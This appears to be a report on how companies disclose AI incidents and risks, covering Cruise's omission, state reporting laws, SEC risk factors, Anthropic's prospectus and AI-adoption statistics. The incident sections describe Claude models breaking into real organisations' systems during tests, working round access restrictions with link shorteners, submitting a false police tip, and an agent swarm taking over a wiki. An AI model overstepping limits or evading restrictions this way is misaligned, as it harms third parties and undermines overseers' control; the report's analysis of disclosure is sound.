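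The two fines came to $2 million, less than 0.01% of the roughly $30 billion at which investors had valued Cruise in early 2021. Other consequences hurt the company much more. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise lost its licence to run driverless cars in California, replaced its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

It is hard to know how much of this damage the omission caused. California's motor-vehicle department also found that the cars posed an "unreasonable risk to public safety", so Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had given a prompt and complete account. The case is therefore weak evidence that honesty would have done Cruise less damage, but it does show that an omission can lead to criminal charges.

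### Why "Level 4" was testable

Shareholders in General Motors (GM), Cruise's majority owner, sued both companies in *Shamoon v. GM*. In March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar decided which of their claims could continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what had happened.

| Statement | Could the claim continue? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
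| The cars had "Level 4" autonomy | Yes, against Cruise and two of its executives | The term has a technical definition, which the cars allegedly did not meet. |
| The cars were "fully driverless" | No | Investors would have understood this to mean that nobody sat at the wheel. |
| The cars ran with "the human out of the loop" | No | The statement could be false, but the allegations did not suggest that the executive who made it knew or was reckless. |
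| The cars were "safer than a human driver" | No | The shareholders gave no comparable figures for human drivers. |
| The car stopped after hitting the pedestrian | Yes, against Cruise and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt | Vogt allegedly approved the public account when he already knew about the dragging. |

Under the industry standard, a Level 4 system must do all the driving within the conditions it is designed for. If it can't continue a trip, it must bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. If, as the shareholders alleged, remote workers directed the cars 2–4% of the time and the cars often stalled in traffic, the system failed both requirements.

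"Fully driverless" had no such definition, so the judge looked at how the companies had used it. They had repeatedly explained that it meant no safety driver in the car, and Cruise had disclosed that it used remote operators. According to the complaint, Cruise employed 1.5 workers per vehicle, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. This reliance on remote workers did not make "fully driverless" false as investors would have understood it.

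The claim about human drivers failed because nobody can test whether a car is safer than a person without comparable crash rates for both. Incomplete crash records therefore make a company's safety claims harder to disprove, whether or not the company intends this.

Pao and colleagues conclude that reports to regulators can become a benchmark for a company's public statements. That works only if the reports are more accurate than the statements. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, so comparing them with its statements to the press would not have revealed the omission. Cruise later commissioned a law firm investigation, which described what executives had known and when, and the judge relied heavily on it.

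The case narrowed in February 2026, when Kumar released GM and its executives because they had not made the statements still at issue, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026).

### Deadlines for frontier developers

New state laws require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to officials. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Pao and colleagues explain. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, which is easier to dispute than a fixed deadline.

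Short deadlines do little about incidents that nobody has noticed. Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that rarely checks its records may have nothing to report and still meet the deadline.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 53 mostly covers events that cause death or injury or involve catastrophic risk. If a model broke into a company's database without hurting anyone, the law probably wouldn't cover it, even though the same behaviour could be dangerous in another setting.

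A report like Cruise's could violate both states' bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk even if it was filed on time. A developer's report that described a model's first mistake but left out a more serious second one would mislead by omission.

SB 53 exempts individual incident reports from public-records requests. From January 2027, the state must publish an annual summary that combines the reports without identifying the developers. For the two invented firms, the summary would show 82 incidents. The careful firm would no longer look worse than its rival, but customers could not compare the two, and nobody could tell from the summary that the real total was 200.

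### Incidents that only a search revealed

Until those summaries appear, developers' own announcements provide most of the public evidence. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later.

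Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had asked Claude models to solve hacking exercises and told them they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the models connected, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data.

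Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. But the earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. A reporting deadline would have affected only the six days between discovery and publication.

The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. If Anthropic had not searched its records, there might have been no complaint to a regulator and no news story.

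The first search also missed some records. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

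The first search had therefore found three of the four incidents now known, and the published total rose to four because Anthropic searched more widely. The wider search is some reassurance that few serious cases remain undetected, although it could have missed any that Claude is bad at recognising.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). In September it described Claude's actions as "misaligned", though only within a narrow scope. Its researchers had altered one record to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions.

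Someone sorting incidents by cause might have classified these as human error in July and as model behaviour in September. The earlier explanation reflected better on Anthropic's product, but it isn't good evidence of concealment, because the July account already included criticism of one model's conduct and the company ran the later tests itself.

Outsiders find some incidents too. Anthropic notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. But the institute can only test models it can access, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld a newer model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. The magazine also reports that OpenAI confirmed an incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board.

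### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026 a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

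The police then found the tip in the website's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it did not mislead an investigation, and the police would probably never have discovered that an AI model had written it.

Anthropic published the case on 9 October in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), alongside others in which Claude had:

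- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have;
- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- used link-shortening services to get around limits on the web pages it could fetch.

The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified every government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names readers have little way to check that the impact was minimal. The police tip is easier to assess because the Philadelphia police made their own statement.

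The company presented the report as part of an effort to publish more about how its models behave, but the disclosure may not have been entirely voluntary. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires it. Some of the 81 days may also have passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, so the delay does not prove that the company withheld the information.

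Publishing the case brought Anthropic bad press. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported the police's complaint that the company had waited months to tell them. Anthropic also cut off live web access in all its internal tests, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). A developer that had never searched its records would have avoided both the bad press and the disruption to its testing.

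Anthropic and OpenAI may appear more often in incident reports partly because they publish more. In September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour. These disclosures are evidence that the incidents happened, but they can't show whether either company's models misbehave more often than those of a company that has published nothing.

### When earlier claims shape the report

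A company's past statements about its AI can affect whether it reports a failure and what it blames. The evidence for these effects varies.

| What the company has said | What it may do after a failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its AI is safe or ready for wide use. | Leave out details that contradict the claim. | Cruise admitted the omission. Its motive is an inference. |
| AI does work that people partly do. | Blame people for the AI's mistakes, or the AI for theirs. | Inferred from the incentives |
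| People make decisions that AI makes. | Record the AI's mistake as a person's. | Inferred from the incentives |
| It reports incidents across all its AI. | Report only those from some products. | A hypothetical example from lawyers |

Cruise is the best evidence for the first row. Kumar found that protecting the company's business and GM's growth was at least as plausible a reason for its misleading account as an innocent one. This was enough to let the claim continue, but it does not prove motive. Executives might have wanted to hide the dragging even if they had never exaggerated what the cars could do.

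Incident reports can also be direct evidence that an advertisement was false. Suppose a company claims, as Pieces Technologies did in Texas, that its AI makes fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries. If it then reports five in its first 100,000, customers have good reason to doubt the claim, because even at a rate of exactly one per 100,000, the chance of five or more would be under 0.4%. A company that had advertised no error rate could report the same five errors without contradicting itself.

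Overstating AI can lead a company to misreport the cause of an incident. Suppose a delivery company advertises fully autonomous robots, but remote workers often steer them. If a robot hits a cyclist, the company can blame the crash on an operator and keep it out of the AI incident figures. But if it has told investors that it has no operators, it might prefer to blame a software fault, and a human error would then be counted as an AI incident.

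Understating AI use is more likely than overstating it to keep incidents out of the record. The invented recruitment agency, for example, tells applicants that its recruiters read every application. If its model started rejecting everyone with a foreign degree, the agency could not report an AI incident without admitting that this statement was false. It could instead call the problem a processing error, or fix the model and tell nobody.

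A company can also exaggerate how well it reports incidents. Pao and colleagues imagine a company whose published procedures cover only one family of models, but whose chief executive tells investors that they cover every system built on its models. Investors might then take a low number of reports as a sign of safety, even though the company is not tracking most of its products.

A reputation for safety can discourage or encourage reporting, depending on what the company has promised. A company that has promised customers its AI won't fail has more to lose by admitting a failure. A promise to disclose failures has the opposite effect, because the company then has more to lose by hiding them. Anthropic has publicly committed to openness about what its models do, which may help explain why it published incidents that the affected organisations had not noticed.

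## How well do companies tell investors about the risks of AI?

Most of the largest US companies now warn investors about AI, but many of their warnings would fit almost any business. A general warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing in November 2026 is unusually frank, but the company's safety reports are more helpful to investors for judging how likely the dangers are.

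### Why lawyers list everything

The SEC requires companies to disclose the material risks of buying their shares in the annual report (Form 10-K) and in the prospectus for a public offering. Companies must explain how each risk affects them, and the SEC discourages them from listing risks that could apply to any business. If the list runs to more than 15 pages, the company must add a short summary.

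Companies write long lists of risks anyway, because warnings protect them in court. Suppose a bank forecasts that AI will halve the cost of its call centres, and the cost then rises. Shareholders who sue will struggle to win if the bank had warned that customers might refuse to talk to a chatbot. The 1995 law that made shareholder suits harder to bring also protects many forecasts that come with "meaningful cautionary statements". The law doesn't cover forecasts made in a company's first public offering, but courts apply a similar principle of their own.

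An extra warning costs the company very little. Using invented figures, a paragraph that takes $2,000 of a lawyer's time and has a one-in-1,000 chance of defeating a $10 million claim is worth $10,000 to the company. This calculation leaves out the effect on readers, who have to find the few important risks among the rest.

A specific admission can increase a company's legal risk. If an insurer discloses that its model wrongly refused 4% of claims last year, customers learn that it may owe them money and regulators learn where to look. Lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer a statement like "Our AI may make mistakes", which gives nobody grounds to sue, unless a judge would find it too vague to count as a meaningful warning.

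### How many companies warn about AI

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) made the broadest count, analysing more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, looked only at the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It updated its figures in *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, dated April 2026 according to Ho's *S&P 500 AI Risk Disclosure Hit 83% in Two Years* (2026).

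| Study | Companies | Share disclosing AI risks |
|---|---|---|
| *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* | More than 7,000 that file with the SEC | 4% in 2020; over 43% in 2024 |
| The Conference Board, first count | S&P 500 | 12% in 2023; 58% in 2024; 72% by August 2025 |
| The Conference Board, second count | S&P 500 | 12% in 2023; 83% by December 2025 |

The rise from 72% to 83% equals about 55 companies in under four months. Most large companies file their annual reports early in the year, so a change in data or method may explain part of the rise. The Conference Board also defines AI broadly. Its definition includes robotics and automation, according to CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025), so a carmaker's warning about faulty assembly robots might count.

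The increase is too large for definitions alone to explain. Disclosure by large European companies also rose sharply after 2023, according to The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026). The number of US financial companies in the S&P 500 that disclosed AI risks grew from 14 to 63 in two years.

In the 2025 count, 38% of S&P 500 companies cited damage to reputation, the most common concern. Another 20% cited cybersecurity, and about one in eight cited law and regulation. *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025) lists privacy, biased results and hallucinations among the worries about reputation. These categories don't identify which of a company's systems could cause the problem.

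*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* found that many disclosures were generic or gave little detail about how the company was reducing the risk. Karasan's data on all AI passages also suggest a lack of detail. Only about 13% of those from 2023 to 2025 described AI in use, and a company can hardly explain what might go wrong with its AI without describing it.

The warnings may still contain some information. Cao and colleagues report in *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that companies that disclosed more AI risks had more volatile share prices. Option prices, which reflect how much investors expect a share to move, showed the same pattern. Investors may have learned something from the warnings, or companies in unpredictable industries may have written more of them. The data end in 2023, when only a fifth of companies mentioned AI in their annual reports.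 Now that four in five large companies warn about AI, a warning does less to distinguish a risky company from a safe one.

Boards appear to have changed less than annual reports. Ho cites the Conference Board's finding that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors have disclosed expertise in AI, up from 1.5% four years earlier, and concludes that boards' ability to oversee the risk has barely improved. The figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because they count only the expertise that companies choose to mention in directors' biographies. Directors also don't need to be able to build a lending model to ask good questions about it.

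### A general warning and a specific one

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which included its preliminary prospectus, contained both general and specific warnings. The table compares two of them, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

| | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording** | Advanced AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". | Anthropic's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". |
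| **Who could have written it** | Any AI developer, and many of its customers | Only a company whose safeguards have failed |
| **What an investor learns** | This kind of harm is possible. | This kind of failure has already happened at Anthropic. |
| **What is still missing** | Which systems, and how likely the harm is | Which safeguards, how often, and with what result |

Anthropic was even more specific elsewhere in the prospectus, where it disclosed its models' break-ins during the cybersecurity tests described earlier, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. With this detail, unlike with the general warning, an investor can ask how Anthropic has changed its tests since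 then.

### When "could" means "already has"

A company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when the company knows it already has. The two leading rulings on this, neither of which involved AI, came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

In *In re Alphabet* (2021), shareholders sued Google's parent company over a fault in the social network Google+. The fault had left users' private data open to outside developers for about three years before Google found it in March 2018. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors, which described privacy failures as something that might happen, had not materially changed. The court allowed the claim to proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

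*In re Facebook* (2023) went further. Facebook had warned that outsiders could gain improper access to users' data, although it knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Facebook argued that it had no reason at the time to think the episode would hurt its business. The court held that the warning could still mislead, because it presented the improper access as hypothetical. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so courts in other parts of the country can still disagree.

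The best argument for Facebook is that a risk factor is about the future. Few people who read that fire could damage a factory will conclude that the factory has never had a fire. If every warning implied that the event had never happened, companies would have to list each past incident, and their lists of risks would grow even longer. The argument is weaker when the past event is recent and serious, because knowing about it would change how investors judge the future risk.

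The same reasoning should apply to AI. Suppose a lender warns that its credit model "could produce biased decisions" a month after its staff found that the model had wrongly rejected 10,000 applicants from one ethnic group. The warning would probably mislead investors under the Ninth Circuit's approach. If the model had wrongly rejected three people and the lender had quickly corrected the mistake, the failure to disclose it would probably not be material.

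Lawyers can reduce the danger by writing "has happened and may happen again", as Anthropic did about its safeguards. This is more honest than saying something "could" happen, but it can become another stock phrase. If a company writes it about every risk, investors learn nothing about the incident that matters.

### What the SEC has asked for

In June 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, described what his staff look for in disclosures about AI. They consider whether a company:

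- clearly defines what it means by AI and explains how the technology could improve its results;
- describes the risks and likely effects for its own business instead of using boilerplate, in as much detail as AI's importance to the company warrants;
- concentrates on how it uses AI or proposes to use it, not on general excitement about the technology;
- has a reasonable basis for what it says about AI's prospects.

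A warning that "AI may expose us to legal, reputational and operational harm" fails the second and third tests. A retailer could do better by writing that it uses a model to set prices in all its shops, that the model once cut prices by mistake, and that employees now approve large changes. The tests are not binding rules, but the regulator's staff can question a company about its filing and ask for changes.

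In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which represents investors' interests to the agency, recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on the business.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins was sceptical, arguing that existing rules already require companies to disclose material developments and that the agency should resist writing special requirements for each new technology. Another objection, that a legal definition of AI would soon be out of date, is weak because the committee wanted each company to explain its own use of the term. The objection that new requirements would produce more boilerplate is more serious for board oversight. A company could comply by writing that its audit committee oversees AI, without saying whether that committee has ever discussed it.

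Both the existing rules and the committee's third proposal depend on materiality, and companies make the first judgement of what is material. If an insurer decides that its claims model is immaterial, neither would force it to describe the model. A required definition would at least help investors compare the companies that do report.

### Anthropic's prospectus as a test

Anthropic regularly publishes technical assessments of its own models, which gives an unusual chance to compare what a company tells investors with what it tells everyone else. It also talked about catastrophe long before it tried to sell shares to the public. The State of AI calls existential risk "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" in those years, since it helped the company stand out from its rivals. Discussing it in a prospectus carries more legal risk, because investors can sue a company over a material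 misstatement in a registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them or was reckless.

Staff had made the lawyers' task harder, because a prospectus that ignored the risk of human extinction would have contradicted Anthropic's own experts. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts that a researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that AI developers were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with the researcher. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the decade above 10% and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

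A long risk section is poor evidence that a company is being candid. The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing run to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's, by Mills's figures. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, who noted that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found much of the filing repetitive.

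The table compares the October version of the prospectus mainly with the *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic published in August. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quote several of the passages. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic later added more text on AI safety in an amended filing.

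| Topic | Prospectus | Safety reports | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models at work inside Anthropic | They could undermine its research and introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or future models. | Expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm. | Both describe the danger, but the *Risk Report* also judges its size. |
| Detecting misalignment | Models have become better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline". | Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but these might be stronger than Anthropic believes. | They agree about the uncertainty but differ in emphasis. |
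| Links between models | Flaws could pass to later models and compound. | Experience with earlier models suggests that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. | One treats the link as a danger, the other as evidence of safety. |
| Sudden progress | Anthropic may notice that development has accelerated only afterwards. | Abilities might change suddenly as models grow. | They broadly agree. |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop them. | Anthropic has updated its threshold for help with novel weapons. | One describes the models, the other a change in policy. |
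| Break-ins during tests | Anthropic found no evidence that models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. | Its September assessment called the models' actions "misaligned" within a narrow scope. | They describe the same kind of conduct differently. |

Much of the difference in tone comes from the purpose of each document. In a risk factor, the company has to explain what could go wrong, and SEC staff often object to reassurance that weakens the warning. In a safety report, Anthropic tries to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, so it argues that the safeguards work. An investor who reads only the prospectus will learn that misaligned models could damage the company, but not that its researchers consider the expected harm low. Reading only the *Risk Report*'s main claims may leave someone too reassured.

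The two statements about successive models are harder to reconcile. A good record with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed a serious flaw in them, because the record would look just as good if a flaw had gone unnoticed and passed to later models. The prospectus therefore identifies a weakness in one line of evidence in the *Risk Report*, although the report also uses others, such as direct tests of the current models.

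The two accounts of the break-ins are compatible. A model that attacks a real company to finish a hacking exercise is still pursuing its assigned task, but by means its developer never intended. "No evidence" of other goals is reassuring about motive, but "misaligned" is a more useful description for an investor who wants to know whether more break-ins could happen.

The largest gap in disclosure concerns the risk of human extinction. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that advanced AI could pose existential risks. That wording does not convey how seriously its leaders take the danger. Nolan reports that chief executive Dario Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz objects to the passive voice and argues that Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

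That criticism is partly fair, because "concerns" could mean the worries of a few employees as easily as those of the chief executive. But Amodei's and Hubinger's figures are personal estimates, and a company would struggle to defend any particular number in court. Both men had also made their views public, so investors would find it difficult to argue that Anthropic had hidden them.

Even a precise figure would be of little use in choosing shares, because an investor who fears extinction can't escape it by buying a different company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public, who face the risks without having bought anything. Despite its warnings, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading, 19 November, according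 to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

Some of the commercial warnings are more useful to the public than the general ones about catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends on building the most capable models and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, the people harmed might have nobody left to pay them, because Anthropic's shareholders could lose at most what they had invested.

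## What can policymakers learn from what companies report about AI?

Company reports can show policymakers roughly which industries use AI most and whether its use is growing. They are a poor guide to how many jobs AI has eliminated or how often it causes harm. Because some companies wrongly claim to use AI and others wrongly deny it, the errors can partly cancel out, and a national total may be nearly right even when many individual answers are wrong.

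### Company reports as a faulty test

Asking companies whether they use AI is like using a medical test that misses some sick people and gives some healthy people a positive result. The share of companies that say yes is:

observed share = (true share × chance that a user says yes) + (share of non-users × chance that a non-user says yes)

Suppose that 30% of companies use AI, that 70% of these users say so, and that 20% of non-users also claim to use it. Among 1,000 companies, the answers would be:

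| | Says yes | Says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses AI** | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| **Does not use AI** | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| **Total** | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

The observed share is 35%, only five percentage points too high. But 140 of the 350 companies that say they use AI, or 40%, do not. A government that sent inspectors to those 350 companies would waste 140 visits and miss 90 companies that do use AI.

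If the government knew both error rates, it could work backwards to the true share. Epidemiologists do this with a formula explained in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*:

true share = (observed share − chance that a non-user says yes) ÷ (chance that a user says yes − chance that a non-user says yes)

Here that is (0.35 − 0.20) ÷ (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.30. The formula fails if users and non-users are equally likely to say yes, because the answers then contain no information about who uses AI.

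The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If the government wrongly assumed that only 10% of non-users say yes, it would estimate the true share at 42%. If it wrongly assumed that 30% do, it would estimate 12.5%.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the correction requires unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy in the setting where it is used. A laboratory can get these by comparing a quick test with a more accurate one. For AI, someone would have to decide what counts as use and then inspect a random sample of companies, including those that said they don't use it. Error rates from one survey may not apply to another, since a company may describe its AI differently to investors and to job applicants.

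The error rates can also change over time. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve (Allen, 2026), suggests that companies may at first have been reluctant to report using generative AI because of security concerns, but that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. If both users and non-users in the example became ten percentage points more likely to say yes, the observed share would rise from 35% to 45% without any change in actual use.

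Misreporting can also make industries look more alike. With the original error rates, reported use would be 25% in an industry where 10% of companies use AI, and 45% in one where 50% do. The industries would still be in the right order, but the gap between them would shrink from 40 percentage points to 20.

### Why adoption figures differ

Recent estimates of how widely businesses use AI range from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes the survey behind the official US figure. Allen compares that survey with a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives and another survey of individuals. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) uses payments by customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports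 a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

| Source | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Two weeks to 3 May 2026 | Share of US businesses that used AI in any business function | 19.8% |
| Survey of individuals | November 2025 | Share of US workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Ramp | October 2026 | Share of Ramp's business customers that paid for an AI product | 56.8% |
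| Atlanta Fed | November 2025 | Share of the US labour force working at firms that have adopted AI | 78% |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | Share of respondents in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 89% |

Lying alone could hardly explain such large gaps. If McKinsey had surveyed the same businesses as the Census Bureau, 19.8% of them really used AI, and all of those users answered honestly, then 86% of the non-users would have had to claim that they used AI for the total to reach 89%. Most of the difference probably comes from whom each organisation asks and what it counts.

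Large companies are more likely to use AI, so a survey's estimate of AI use is higher when it weights companies by their number of employees. Suppose nine shops with ten employees each do not use AI, but a chain with 910 employees does. Only 10% of these businesses use AI, but 91% of the employees work for one that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) shows the same effect in the Census Bureau's survey, where 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

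That is still far below the Atlanta Fed's 78%, which is also weighted toward large employers. Executives may know more about their company's AI than the person who fills in a government form, but they may also feel more pressure to say they use it. About a tenth of respondents to the Census Bureau's survey said they did not know whether their company used AI. Even if all of their companies did, the official share at the end of 2025 would have been only about 29% instead of 18%.

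The wording of a survey question greatly affects how much AI use companies report. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about AI in any business function, and reported use in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%. A factory that used AI only to draft emails could truthfully have answered no before the change and yes afterwards.

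Most businesses do not answer the official survey. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) puts the average response rate to its AI questions at 16%. The Census Bureau adjusts its results for non-response, but it does not know whether the businesses that did not respond use AI. A reported 18% would mean a true share of just over 30% if users were half as likely as non-users to respond, and about 10% if they were twice as likely.

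Payment records avoid these problems but have others. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) put the share of US businesses paying for AI in March at 50.4%, compared with a government estimate of 18.9%, and called surveys "often unreliable, unsourced, and disconnected from actual business behavior". Ramp's data come from companies that chose to use its services, which may not be typical. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the data also miss free tools and AI features built into other software. The investor Benaich points out in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that a payment doesn't prove anyone used the product.

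A yes-or-no measure of adoption also counts a company that buys one chatbot subscription the same as one that runs much of its business on AI. According to Kharazian, the median firm spends $16.32 per employee on AI each month, while the top 1% spend a median of $10,200. That 1% accounts for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Employers and workers can disagree about how much AI is used at work without either being dishonest. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares surveys of both groups in Europe in 2024. Slovenian companies reported using AI about as often as German and Austrian ones, but Slovenian workers reported using generative AI only about half as often. Workers may not notice AI that runs in the background. Elsewhere, workers reported more use than their employers' answers suggested, perhaps because they had started using chatbots on their own.

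The organisations that publish the figures may have their own interests. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, and both publish widely cited surveys of the market for business AI. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement between four such sources to differences in what they measure, but finds that the rest is in the direction one would expect from each publisher's investments. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has a reason to show that its clients' competitors are already using AI.

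Allen recommends using the Census Bureau's survey to estimate the share of businesses that use AI, the survey of individuals to estimate the share of workers who do, and the Atlanta Fed's survey to set an upper limit on how many have access to it. This seems right, as long as nobody compares official figures from before and after the question changed.

Annual reports can help policymakers compare AI use across industries. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scored what large US companies wrote about their AI use and compared the average for each industry with the official survey. The correlation was 0.76, which suggests the reports rank industries in roughly the right order. But the correlation, like Ju's rankings, would not reveal exaggeration if every company exaggerated to the same degree.

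### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count covers only announced layoffs, so it leaves out hiring freezes and workers who left and were not replaced.

Counts like this vary greatly from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. That drop is too large and too fast to reflect a change in AI's ability to replace workers, so the count probably depends on a few large announcements and on the reasons companies choose to give. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that such announcements picked up again in November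 and that the total for 2026 had reached 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts.

New York's official records look very different. Employers planning mass layoffs must file a notice with the state, and since March 2025 the form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Employers that answer yes must name the technology. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation.

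If all these companies answered accurately, automation probably contributed to fewer than 2% of such layoffs. However, the state added the question without changing the underlying law, and employers may not know whether they have to answer it. They also lack a definition of automation and may think the box applies only if automation was the sole cause. The blank boxes are therefore weak evidence both that AI caused no job losses in New York and that companies lied.

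The two sets of figures also cover different things. A few large employers can account for much of the national total, whereas each New York company files its own notices. A better test would compare what the same company told investors and the state about the same layoffs. More of the state records needed for this should become available, because Connecticut began requiring employers to address AI in their layoff notices in October 2026, and California will do so from July 2027.

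### Do companies blame AI too often or too rarely?

The best-known evidence that companies exaggerate AI's role in job cuts is a December 2025 survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume.org, which helps people write résumés. According to its press release, *The Great Turnover*, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better" with stakeholders than financial constraints. HR Dive describes these managers as framing the cuts as driven by AI, which is a stronger claim, because a manager can emphasise AI when it was one of several real causes.

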